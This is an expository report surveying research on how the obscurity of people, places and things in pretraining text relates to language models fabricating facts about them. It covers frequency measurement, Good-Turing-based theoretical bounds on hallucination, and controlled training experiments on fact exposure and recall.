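# How the obscurity of a person, place or thing affects what language models invent about it

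## What counts as obscure and what counts as invented

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer well about famous people, places and things and poorly about obscure ones. A poor answer may be an admission of ignorance or a confident falsehood. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested twelve models on USTC Hackergame, a student security contest that the Linux User Group of the University of Science and Technology of China has run every year since 2014. The contest's challenges have idiosyncratic Chinese titles. Li asked the models to name challenges from particular years and checked the replies against the contest's archives. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, described the contest correctly but gave the same list of invented titles ("Hello World", "Maze", "Calculator" and so on) for nine different years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, listed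 about nineteen real titles for 2023, and most of the later models tested also listed real ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, was the only model to give the right founding year for the Hackergame contest, but it still made up the challenge titles. Claude Opus 4.7, from the same month, gave mostly real titles but the wrong founding year. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model "knows" Hackergame. Each model can produce some facts about the contest and not others, and the errors come when a question asks for a fact the model can't produce.

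### How rare most things are

Nearly all of a model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining, the first stage of training. Developers train the model to predict the next word in trillions of words of text, much of it from the web. This adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that make up the model. Parametric knowledge is what the finished model can produce from its parameters alone, without searching. An entity is any nameable thing, such as a person, a town, a paper or a software package. Its pretraining frequency is the number of training documents or passages that mention it or state some fact about it. An entity is obscure if its pretraining frequency is low.

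These frequencies are extremely uneven. They roughly follow Zipf's law, best known from word counts, under which the *n*th most frequent item appears about 1/*n* as often as the most frequent one. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, found this pattern for country names in the training text of OLMo 2, a model family whose developers publish the text. China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times, and Luxembourg is still far better known than Hackergame. If the law held exactly for a million entities, the top thousand would take about 52% of all mentions. The other 999,000 would share the rest, and the least mentioned would appear a millionth as often as the most mentioned. The many rarely mentioned entities are called the long tail.

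Whether something is obscure to a model depends on how often it appears in the training text, which covers the world unevenly. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts the causes of sparsity into language, culture, specialist field and time. A holiday that a whole region celebrates can be obscure to a model because people there write little online, or write in a language that is rare in the training text. Last week's news is obscure because the developers stopped collecting text before it happened.

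### Three ways to invent

In this report, a fabrication is a specific claim that a model states as fact but that is false or about something that doesn't exist. Much of the literature uses the looser term "hallucination". Fabrications arise in three ways, which differ in where the name of the person, place or thing comes from.

A model can give false details about a real but obscure entity, as GPT-4o did with Hackergame. To catch this, a checker needs the truth about each detail, which is often hard to find for obscure things.

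A model can also describe a nonexistent entity that the user named. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built more than 60,000 such names by recombining pieces of real ones ("nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry") and discarded any that appeared in a corpus of over two trillion tokens, or word pieces. Answers about these entities are easy to check because any information about them counts as invention. Models that correctly denied a thing's existence when asked about it directly would often explain its meaning when the question was worded as if it existed.

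A model can also invent a name when the user hasn't given one. A user might ask for five papers on a topic, or for the code that matches a diagnosis, and get a paper or code that does not exist. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) documents recent models returning concept codes that are not in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical concepts.

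The Hackergame lists are a borderline case, because a false detail about a real contest was also the name of a nonexistent challenge. The distinction is still useful, because "obscurity" means something different in each category. A real entity has a high or low frequency in the pretraining text, while a made-up name has a frequency of zero by construction. An open request contains no entity that could be popular or obscure, so obscurity there depends on how well the training text covers the topic.

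### Attempts and errors

A model can also decline to answer, or say that it does not know. This is abstention, and accuracy figures hide it, because they count an "I don't know" and a confident falsehood alike as failures. The fabrication rate, the share of all requests that end in a fabrication, keeps them apart:

fabrication rate = P(the model attempts an answer) × P(the answer is wrong, given an attempt)

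The last term is the conditional error rate. This table uses made-up figures to show how the two terms can have opposing effects.

| Entity (made-up figures) | Attempts | Wrong, given an attempt | Fabrication rate | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 99% | 3% | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| Middling | 80% | 40% | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| Obscure | 15% | 90% | 13.5% | 1.5% | 85% |

Accuracy falls with each row of the table, but fabrication peaks in the middle. From the middling row to the obscure row, attempts fall by a factor of more than five, while the conditional error rate only a little more than doubles. If the model attempted more than about 36% of the obscure questions instead of 15%, the peak would move to the obscure row. If a model never declines, its fabrication rate is 100% minus its accuracy, so fabrication keeps rising as accuracy falls and cannot peak in the middle.

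*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts LLaMA-3-8B's answers into correct and incorrect, with no category for declined answers. About 5% were correct for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 52% for those with the most, so the share counted as incorrect fell from about 95% to 48%. When models can decline to answer, two that are equally accurate may fabricate at different rates. The benchmark *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares models' answers with reference descriptions of entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave a matching description 38.8% of the time, but Llama fabricated in 30% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%. The remainders imply that Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%.

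The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of model. Li reports wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and refusals together, excluding correct ones. This is a sensible measure of how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. On the made-up table, it gives 75% for famous entities, 62% for middling ones and 14% for obscure ones. For the same imaginary model, this rate falls with obscurity, while wrong answers rise as a share of attempts (3%, 40% and 90%) and peak for middling entities as a share of all requests. Papers use "hallucination rate" for more than one of these measures.

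When a user names an entity that does not exist, every attempted answer is wrong, so the fabrication rate equals the share of requests that the model attempts, also known as the false acceptance rate. In open requests, one reply may contain ten names, so counting fabrications per name or per reply can give very different figures.

### Measuring obscurity

Pretraining frequency is the number of times a person, place or thing is mentioned in a model's training text. The developers of most commercial models keep that text secret, so researchers either count mentions in an open corpus or use a popularity proxy, a public statistic such as Wikipedia page views.

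It is hard to count how many documents cover a given fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, ran an entity linker, a program that decides which entity a stretch of text refers to, over 2.1 terabytes of text. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then read a sample of 300 documents that this method had picked out for quiz questions, and found that 33% contained the answer and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting only the documents that mention Dante would be simpler, but such single-entity counts did not track accuracy at all for the questions that matter most here, those whose two entities appeared together fewer than five times.

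Their counts also covered only English text, so they would badly undercount a contest with Chinese titles. But the counts carry over well from one corpus to another. Across five English corpora, the rank correlations (1 means an identical ordering, 0 no relation) were between 0.87 and 0.97, which gives some support for using an open corpus in place of a secret one. However, the quiz questions behind those correlations mostly concern facts with a hundred or more supporting documents, and the agreement may be worse for facts with fewer.

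Searching the corpus for the name as a string of characters takes less computation, but it finds other things with the same name and misses passages that use a different one, as Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) show in *LMEnt*. "Buffalo" is a city, an animal and a football team, and a passage about the team may say only "the Bills" or "the team". As Gottesman and colleagues retrieved more passages per entity, at least 97% of those from their linked index were still about the right entity. The share fell to 84% for an exact search for the main name, and to 27% for a search that ignored capitals and added every known alias. Adding aliases to catch missed mentions mostly brought in passages about other entities. In the small models they trained on this text, accuracy tracked the number of passages containing both subject and answer more closely than it tracked page views.

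Even a perfect count of an entity's mentions doesn't show which of its names the text uses, and a celebrity can be obscure under a birth name. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked the same factual questions using different names for the same subject. Pythia-12B, an open model, gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but gave actor for Jack Back, Guetta's pseudonym. In a pilot test, the model got 23.7% of such pairs right under one name and wrong under the other. Accuracy correlated with the total count for the entity and, in many of the comparisons, separately with the count for the particular name.

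Page views avoid this work, and most studies of popularity use them in some form. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) classes entities with fewer than 1,000 monthly views as long-tail and those with more than 100,000 as popular. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) averages page views, page length and external links into a fame score for scientists. But page views measure how often people look up an entity, not how much text about it a model can learn from. A plumber or a small software package usually has no page at all. Counts of links between Wikipedia's language editions measure how widely editors have covered an entity, but they are a poor measure of how much text about it exists in any one language.

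The usual proxy for a researcher's obscurity is their citation count, which can be wrong when researchers share a name. Li looked into highly cited computer scientists whom models failed to recognise and found that some were database errors, credited with citations that belonged to namesakes in chemistry or medicine. Citations and the related h-index together explained only about 35% of the variation in recognition. Li would like to measure "effective mention frequency", the number of training documents that state the specific fact in question under the specific name in question. For example, thousands of documents may name a famous bridge, but few of them give the year it opened. Nobody observes this quantity directly, so every available measure is an approximation.

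The SNOMED CT study found almost no relation between how common a medical concept is and how often models got its code wrong (a correlation of −0.04). This result is hard to interpret because the study measured frequency in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. Frequency may not matter for codes, or hospital notes may be a poor guide to how often concepts appear on the web.

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) made the most direct check on page views in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. They indexed the complete training text of the OLMo 3 models, a 7.4-trillion-token version of the open Dolma corpus. They drew 5,000 each of people, locations, organisations, works of art and products from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, then counted how often each entity's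 remaining names occurred in the training text. They kept the 200 least and the 200 most frequent entities of each type, 2,000 in all, and compared their counts with Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024.

Over all 2,000 entities the rank correlation averaged about 0.76, from 0.69 for products to 0.83 for locations. Mozafari and colleagues take this as proof that the two measures are closely related, but much of the correlation comes from the sampling. A measure that only placed the top 200 above the bottom 200, with a random order inside each group, would score 0.75 by arithmetic alone. Inside the groups the correlation is much weaker, at 0.41 among the most frequent entities and 0.10 among the least frequent, where it is practically zero for people and locations. Some of that weakness is expected, since any correlation shrinks when the range is narrow. But the rare entities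 still had a detectable order, because when the larger OLMo model was asked which of two rare entities was more popular, it produced rankings that correlated with the counts at 0.31.

Page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they are close to useless for ranking the obscure ones. A drop in accuracy between broad popularity bands therefore deserves some trust, while a bend in the curve within the lowest band could be noise in the page views. The study has no results for the middle of the range, where fabrication would peak in a model like the one in the made-up table, because it left out the 4,600 entities of each type between the two extremes.

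## Theory: why facts seen once lead to errors

The best-developed theory of fabrication relies on an estimate of how often facts missing from the training text would come up. No one can count the missing facts, but the facts that the text states exactly once are a good basis for this estimate.

### Estimating what is missing

Suppose that a model's training text consists of twenty documents, each giving one person's birthday. Eight give Einstein's, five give Marie Curie's, two give a local mayor's, and the other five each give a different private person's. We can estimate how likely the next document is to be about someone new by setting aside each document in turn and checking whether the other nineteen mention the same person. They don't only when the document is about one of the five private people. That happens for five documents in twenty, so the chance that the twenty-first is about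 someone new should be about 25%.

This is Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It uses the share of observations that appear exactly once to estimate the total probability of everything not yet seen, called the missing mass. The method works for any distribution of frequencies. Twenty documents give only a rough estimate, but the error shrinks approximately in proportion to one over the square root of the number of documents.

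The estimate is a share of documents, not people. In the example, five of the eight people (62.5%) appear once, but they account for only 25% of the documents.

### A limit for calibrated models

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) turned this estimate into a lower limit on how often a model fabricates. The limit applies to arbitrary facts, which no rule determines. A person's birthday is one example, because knowing a million other birthdays doesn't help a model predict it. Sums are not arbitrary, because a model that has learned to add can work out sums that no document contains.

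The limit also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average. This is a weak requirement, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day also meets it.

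In the birthday example, about a quarter of future documents would be about someone new. About a quarter of a calibrated model's output must therefore be birthdays that weren't in its training data. The model has no basis for picking the right date out of 365, so nearly all of these birthdays are false, even though every training document was accurate.

Kalai and Vempala prove this for an idealised setting in which each document contains at most one fact, all the facts are true, and the model writes without a prompt. In its simplest form, which holds with 99% confidence, the result is:

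fabrication rate ≥ MF − Mis − 300 × (facts ÷ falsehoods) − 7/√n

MF, the "monofact" rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by *n*, the number of training documents. Mis is the model's miscalibration, from 0 for a calibrated model up to 1. The third term is small when plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, and the last term is small when there are many documents. With a million documents, the last term subtracts 0.7 percentage points. With the example's twenty documents, it exceeds 1, so the inequality is uninformative and the example only illustrates the reasoning.

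The third term is large for birthdays. False birthdays outnumber true ones by only 364 to 1, so the term comes to 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The original formula therefore guarantees almost nothing about birthdays at 99% confidence. It works well for statements with many parts that can vary, such as Kalai and Vempala's example of someone called Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. If half of the posts like this appear exactly once, a calibrated model should fabricate about half of the time when it generates them.

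The minimum rate at which a calibrated model fabricates cannot be much higher than the monofact rate. Kalai and Vempala show this with a simple program that memorises every fact in its training text. Most of the time it repeats one of these facts, but with a probability equal to the monofact rate it picks an unseen statement at random. The program is very nearly calibrated, and it never fabricates more often than the monofact rate.

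That program also shows that this section's title could be misread. It correctly recalls the facts it saw once, and all of its errors concern facts it never saw. In the theory, facts seen once are evidence of how much is missing, just as sighting many species only once suggests to a biologist that others remain unsighted. The size of the effect is less consistent in real models. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the weights on the monofact rate and on miscalibration changed so much between models and datasets that they kept only the qualitative relationship.

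### From writing to judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2023 result to include prompts and the option for a model to say that it doesn't know. The preprint dates from September 2025, and *Nature* published a version in May 2026. Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

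Their argument compares writing with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid. Picture a test in which half of the items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and the other half are errors, drawn evenly from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. It marks a statement as valid if it would produce that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

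error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ is a form of miscalibration, explained below.

The inequality follows from the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts an error as valid, that error makes up more than the threshold share of its output, 1/|E|. A model that accepts a tenth of all possible errors therefore produces them at least a tenth of the time. The model can also fail by rejecting valid statements. Suppose the rejected statements make up a tenth of the training text. If the model is calibrated, about a tenth of its output must then consist of statements below the threshold. Most of these are errors, because there are too few valid statements to make up that tenth when each can account for at most 1/|E| of the output. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of failure affects only half of the test.

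δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining. If it were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by one common factor would improve the model's predictions, and training would already have made that change.

For birthdays the judging task is hopeless whenever the person is absent from the training text, because nothing marks out the right date. To put a number on this, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible ones. The training text answers each question some of the time and otherwise has "I don't know". Their theorem holds with at least 99% probability:

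err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term err is the fabrication rate, since "I don't know" counts as a valid response. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by *N*, the number of training examples. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question *c*, and the formula uses the smallest such number across all questions.

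With 364 wrong dates the second term is only about half a percentage point, so this version does work for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong just after pretraining. The correction for sample size can still lower that figure considerably. Before subtracting δ, the guaranteed minimum is about 19% with a billion training examples but under 8% with a million. As in the earlier paper, a matching result shows that a calibrated model can come close to the singleton rate, so the theorem is about as strong as it could be.

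### What the theorem means for a single entity

Both results concern an average over all questions, weighted by how often each comes up in the training text, so Einstein's birthday counts far more than a private person's. A singleton rate of 20% therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 20% chance of being wrong about any particular person. The model could be right about nearly everyone in the text and still be wrong about everyone outside it.

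Predicting how the error rate for a single entity depends on how often it is mentioned requires a further assumption. Suppose a model remembers every birthday it has read and guesses the rest. If a training text of a given length would state someone's birthday λ times on average, the chance that it never does is about e^(−λ). The model would then be wrong about 90% of the time for an average of 0.1 mentions, 37% for one, 5% for three, and under 1% for five.

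On this account, fabrication rises with obscurity only among facts with fewer than about five expected mentions. Inventions about better-documented facts need another explanation. Kalai and Vempala discuss this problem for references to books and articles. Even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on institutional pages and in several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, yet invented references were among the best-known fabrications when Kalai and Vempala wrote. They suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible, since a model's parameters must store much besides article titles.

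The singleton rate also depends on the amount of training text. If each of the million entities in the Zipf example above had one fact, and a million single-fact documents were drawn at random, the documents would, by calculation, cover about 217,000 of the facts, and about 150,000 of those would appear once. That is 69% of the facts covered but only 15% of the documents. With ten million documents the singleton rate falls to 2.6%, and with a hundred million it is practically zero. Kalai and Vempala note that under such distributions a constant share of *entities* often appears once however large the dataset grows, but their formula uses the share of documents.

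New facts keep appearing in real text, because people keep holding meetings and eating lunches, and someone may record each of them once. Developers also remove duplicate passages from training text, which turns some repeated facts into singletons, or facts that appear only once. The singleton rate for everyday events may therefore never fall to zero. But for a fixed set of things, such as towns or published papers, the theory predicts that more text would eventually remove this cause of fabrication.

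### Facts seen but not stored

A model's capacity also limits how many facts it can store, and training on more text does not remove this limit. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its training text, so storing a fact helps more if the fact comes up often. If every fact takes up the same amount of space and the model has room for *K* of them, it does best to store the *K* most frequent facts and drop the rest.

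Under Zipf's law, a model has to store twice as many facts to reach those half as frequent, and ten times as many to reach those a tenth as frequent. This table applies the rule to the same million facts.

| Facts stored | Frequency of the rarest stored fact, relative to the most common | Mentions covered | Mentions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 52% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 1/10,000 | 68% | 32% |
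| 100,000 | 1/100,000 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 1/1,000,000 | 100% | 0% |

Each tenfold increase in capacity covers another 16% of mentions. The first step in the table takes 9,000 extra facts, and the last takes 900,000. A model with room for 100,000 facts would miss 16% of mentions even if each of the million facts appeared many times in its training data, which would bring the singleton rate close to zero.

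A model can forget someone's date of birth and still have learned that a date follows the words "was born on". If it is calibrated, it will keep producing dates there, and most of them will be wrong. Forgetting the date would not by itself make the model invent one.

This fits the 2025 framework, whose version of the inequality for "poor models" replaces the model's own error rate in judging with the lowest rate that any model of the same kind could achieve. If the facts behind 16% of mentions don't fit, the best available judge has no information about them and can do no better than reject every statement about them. It gets about 8% of the whole test wrong, because only half of the test statements are valid. Doubling that gives 16% again.

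The storage argument is only a sketch. Some facts take less space than others because they partly follow from facts already stored, as a town's country follows from its region. Training is also unlikely to sort facts so neatly by frequency, so recall probably declines gradually as facts get rarer, with no sharp cutoff. Unlike the singleton theory, the storage argument implies that a larger model trained on the same text should recall more rare facts.

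### Chatbots and the option to decline

The theorems apply to base models, which have been through pretraining only. Developers turn these into chatbots through further training, called post-training, which can make them less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The theorem subtracts miscalibration from the minimum fabrication rate, so enough miscalibration removes that minimum. Every chatbot that people use has had some post-training, so the theorem does not guarantee a minimum for them.

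The theorem also doesn't apply to a system that can decline freely. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never fabricates, but it is not calibrated in their sense, because "I don't know" appears far more often in its answers than in ordinary text. A base model is trained to imitate ordinary text, in which people seldom start a sentence about someone's birthday only to say they don't know the date.

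The theory therefore predicts that fabrication rises steadily with obscurity only for a model that nearly always answers, and it allows for the mid-range peak in the earlier made-up table. Kalai and colleagues attribute the fabrications that remain after post-training largely to benchmarks that score a wrong guess the same as "I don't know".

### Objections and replies

Kalai and Vempala argue that language models would make errors even if writing one word at a time caused none, because they are trained to match the distribution of text. Many people suspect that models fabricate because they write word by word and can start a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala reply that any probability distribution over whole documents is also a distribution over next words, so the two descriptions are mathematically the same. They accept that a real model with limited computing power may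 still get stuck in such a sentence.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model doesn't have to be calibrated to fabricate. Under the same assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that puts any of its output on statements outside its training text, which they call innovation, will fabricate with high probability. Making a model less calibrated therefore doesn't prevent fabrication unless the model also stops making new statements. For chatbots, this means that miscalibration removes the guaranteed minimum without making the model any more truthful. A model could avoid fabricating by only repeating its training text or by declining to answer.

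Das and Srivastava also conclude that more training data alone cannot eliminate fabrication once innovation occurs. This is compatible with the falling singleton rate calculated above. With more text, a calibrated model should produce unseen statements less often, but those it does produce are no more likely to be true.

Some researchers have used computability theory to show that hallucination is inevitable, in the sense that any model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that, even so, the probability of meeting such an input can be made as small as one likes with enough good data and a suitable algorithm. The proof does not show that anyone could realistically assemble the data. This is a serious gap for obscure entities, because often nobody has written the text that a model would need.

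OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 preprint for general readers, gives another argument that hallucination is not inevitable, which is that models can abstain when they are uncertain. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) grants that a system that always abstains never fabricates, but points out that the problem then becomes coverage, or how many questions the system can be guaranteed to answer. OpenAI similarly concedes that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. The two sides are closer than their wording suggests. A model can avoid fabricating, but only by leaving some questions unanswered, and it must leave the most unanswered on the subjects it knows least about.

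Kalai and colleagues say that search reduces fabrication, but a model trained to guess may still guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. They also acknowledge that their framework treats longer answers crudely, since it counts a biography with one false date as an error just as it does one that is false throughout.

The assumption most open to challenge is that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that this assumption would make scientific discovery practically impossible, since a model could never do better than chance on anything new. They instead assume a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If half of the frontier statements a model produces are true, it makes one discovery for every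 fabrication. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training sets with more facts seen once led to more correct proposals.

Kalai and Vempala had already conceded that their assumption may fail for facts with a mildly systematic component, and that a model might fabricate less about people who eat the same lunch every day. This matters for obscure entities because many questions about them are partly guessable. A model that has never read about a small German town may still work out the country from the town's name, but the name gives no clue to the year the town got its charter. A model's error rates on two questions about the same obscure town can therefore be very different, even if the training text answers neither.

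## Training experiments that control how often a fact is seen

Famous things appear in text more often than obscure ones, but more people also write about them, in more varied words and contexts, so a correlation between fame and accuracy can't show that frequency itself makes the difference. To isolate the effect of frequency, some researchers train models on facts they have invented or selected, and decide how many times each one appears. An exposure is one appearance of a fact during training.

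### Varying the share of facts seen once

Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by changing the monofact rate. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a statement based only on the item before it. Each statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. A bigram model fabricates by combining parts of different real statements. For example, after naming a real film and its director, it may continue with the genre of another film by the same director.

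Miao and Kearns trained each model on 10,000 statements drawn from distributions that ranged from very uneven, where a few statements appeared many times, to fairly even, where most appeared once. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the models' output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

The theoretical minimum fabrication rate is roughly the monofact rate minus miscalibration, so a calibrated model would have had to fabricate nearly all the time at the top of that range. The bigram models fabricated only half the time, which is consistent with the bound only if they were badly miscalibrated. Miscalibration rose with the monofact rate, but Miao and Kearns did not strictly check the inequality, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

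Miao and Kearns then kept the monofact rate fixed and changed the miscalibration. After training a bigram model, they counted some of its statements a second time, which made the model overconfident in them. Miscalibration rose and fabrication fell. Once they had counted every statement twice, the proportions were the same as at the start, and both measures returned to their original levels. They also fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, two small transformers (the type of network behind modern chatbots), on synthetic biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced fabrication by up to 40%, with statistically significant reductions in six of eight configurations.

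This repetition would probably not help a user who asks about an obscure person. The fabrication rate in these experiments comes from text that a model writes without being asked a question, and repetition steers that text towards the repeated facts. When the models had to fill in a missing detail, they were about as accurate as before.

### How many exposures a fact needs

The monofact rate describes a whole training set. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied what happens to a single fact as a model sees it more often. They generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. Each biography gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, chosen at random so that a model could not infer one from another. Excluding the name, each person's details contain about 47.6 bits of information.

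Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with up to half a billion parameters and calculated from the models' predictions how many bits each had stored. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and about 1 bit after 100. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the details of about 4.2 million people at 1,000 exposures and about half as many at 100. An exposure is one statement of a fact, so a single pass through the training text may include a thousand exposures to a well-known fact, in different words.

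The gap between common and rare facts widened when other material made up most of the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much "junk", including facts that each appeared extremely rarely. At 100 exposures, the model's capacity for the useful facts was a twentieth of what it had been without junk. At 300 exposures it was a third of that same baseline, and even 1,000 exposures did not quite restore it. A fact that appears 100 times may be well stored or almost entirely lost, depending on what else is in the text. Putting a special marker before every useful passage reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to starting each Wikipedia paragraph with the site's address, so that the model can learn which sources are rich in facts.

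Other estimates of capacity are higher. Li cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues (2025) of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Li also cites Lu and colleagues (2024), who calculated that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. None of these figures measures how much a model fabricates.

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, measured wrong answers. A knowledge graph is a database of three-part facts, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. Hron and colleagues trained models with between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters on these facts, showing each fact once per pass through the training data. They then gave the models the first two parts of a fact and had them complete the third. The models had no way to decline, so every answer was either correct or a fabrication.

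When the training set held 1% of the graph, or about 6.5 million facts, a model needed 20 or more passes to get close to its lowest error rate. The largest models with the longest training were still wrong on about 5% of the facts they had seen. Always taking the most probable answer, instead of sampling one at random, lowered this to about 1.5%. On facts missing from the training set, every model was wrong at least half the time.

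These results agree with the theory's storage argument. Larger models made fewer errors on the same training set, and a model of a given size made more errors when the set contained more facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's thousand exposures filled a model to its limit, so that figure isn't directly comparable with Hron and colleagues' twenty. Hron and colleagues' best models were about ten times larger than the size usually considered optimal for that much text, and probably had spare capacity.

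Training for more passes kept reducing errors on facts in the training set, but it eventually increased errors on facts outside the set, which the models could only guess.

### When fabrication about strangers begins

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models with 44 million parameters on fictional biographies similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's. During training, they repeatedly tested the models on people who were in the training text and people who were not.

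The models learned in three phases. In the first, very short phase, they learned overall statistics, such as how many people come from each city. In the second, they stopped improving for a long time, performing as well as a model could without knowing anything about any particular person. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the training text. The models began to connect individuals with their own details only in the third phase.

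During the plateau, a model given an unfamiliar name spread its prediction over the possible cities according to how common each was. Most guesses drawn from that spread would be wrong, but their low probabilities would show that they were guesses. Once the model began to recall people in its training data, it also began to predict specific wrong cities for unfamiliar names with too much confidence. It was still less confident about these names than about people in its training data.

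Zucchet and colleagues suggest that these errors may be a counterpart of accurate recall in current models. During the plateau, the models were developing the internal connections needed to look up stored details by name. A plausible explanation for the errors is that this lookup produces some detail for any name, even one with nothing stored under it, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

Mentioning a few people very often in the training text can help a model learn about the rest. Zucchet and colleagues varied how unequal the frequencies were, using an exponent that is 0 when everyone is equally common and 1 under Zipf's law. The plateau was shortest at values between 0.6 and 0.8. After the plateau, equal frequencies were better, because a model learns about the rarest people last. The best results came from starting with a small group of people and adding everyone else later.

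### Competition between common and rare facts

The theory says that a calibrated model makes things up about facts it never saw or could not store. The theory does not explain why a model would be wrong about a fact it has seen many times. One possible reason is that a more common fact interferes with the model's recall.

A fact's frequency relative to competing facts can matter as well as its absolute frequency. Suppose a model has seen the right answer 2 times and a wrong answer 28 times in similar contexts. By frequency alone, the odds are 14 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. If the question contains a clue that favours the right answer by 5 to 1, the odds become 14 to 5, and the model still chooses the wrong answer. The result would be the same with 200 and 2,800 exposures. But the model might correctly recall a fact it had seen only 20 times if nothing similar competed with it.

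*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a formal version of this argument. In one example, a model must choose which physicist, Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein, "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The description rules out Einstein, but his name and special relativity occur together so often that the model may choose him anyway. The proof assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations. This assumption fails if the model has often seen both in the same context and learned when each applies.

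Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, measured this kind of competition in models that they trained from scratch. They made pairs of statements that had most of their words in common but ended differently, like "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". One kind appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. An error was a case where the model gave the common ending to the rare beginning, as in "Happy Groundhog Year". Zhang and colleagues divided the rate of these errors by the rate at which the model gave that ending correctly, and found that the result, *R*, followed a simple rule:

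R = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

*P* is the ratio of the two frequencies, and α and P₀ are constants that depend on the experiment. Under this rule, every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to the error rate, whether from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. Errors also increased when the distinctive words made up a smaller part of the sentence. Zhang and colleagues used the constants from these experiments to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. Their predictions were off by an average of 8% of the actual rate.

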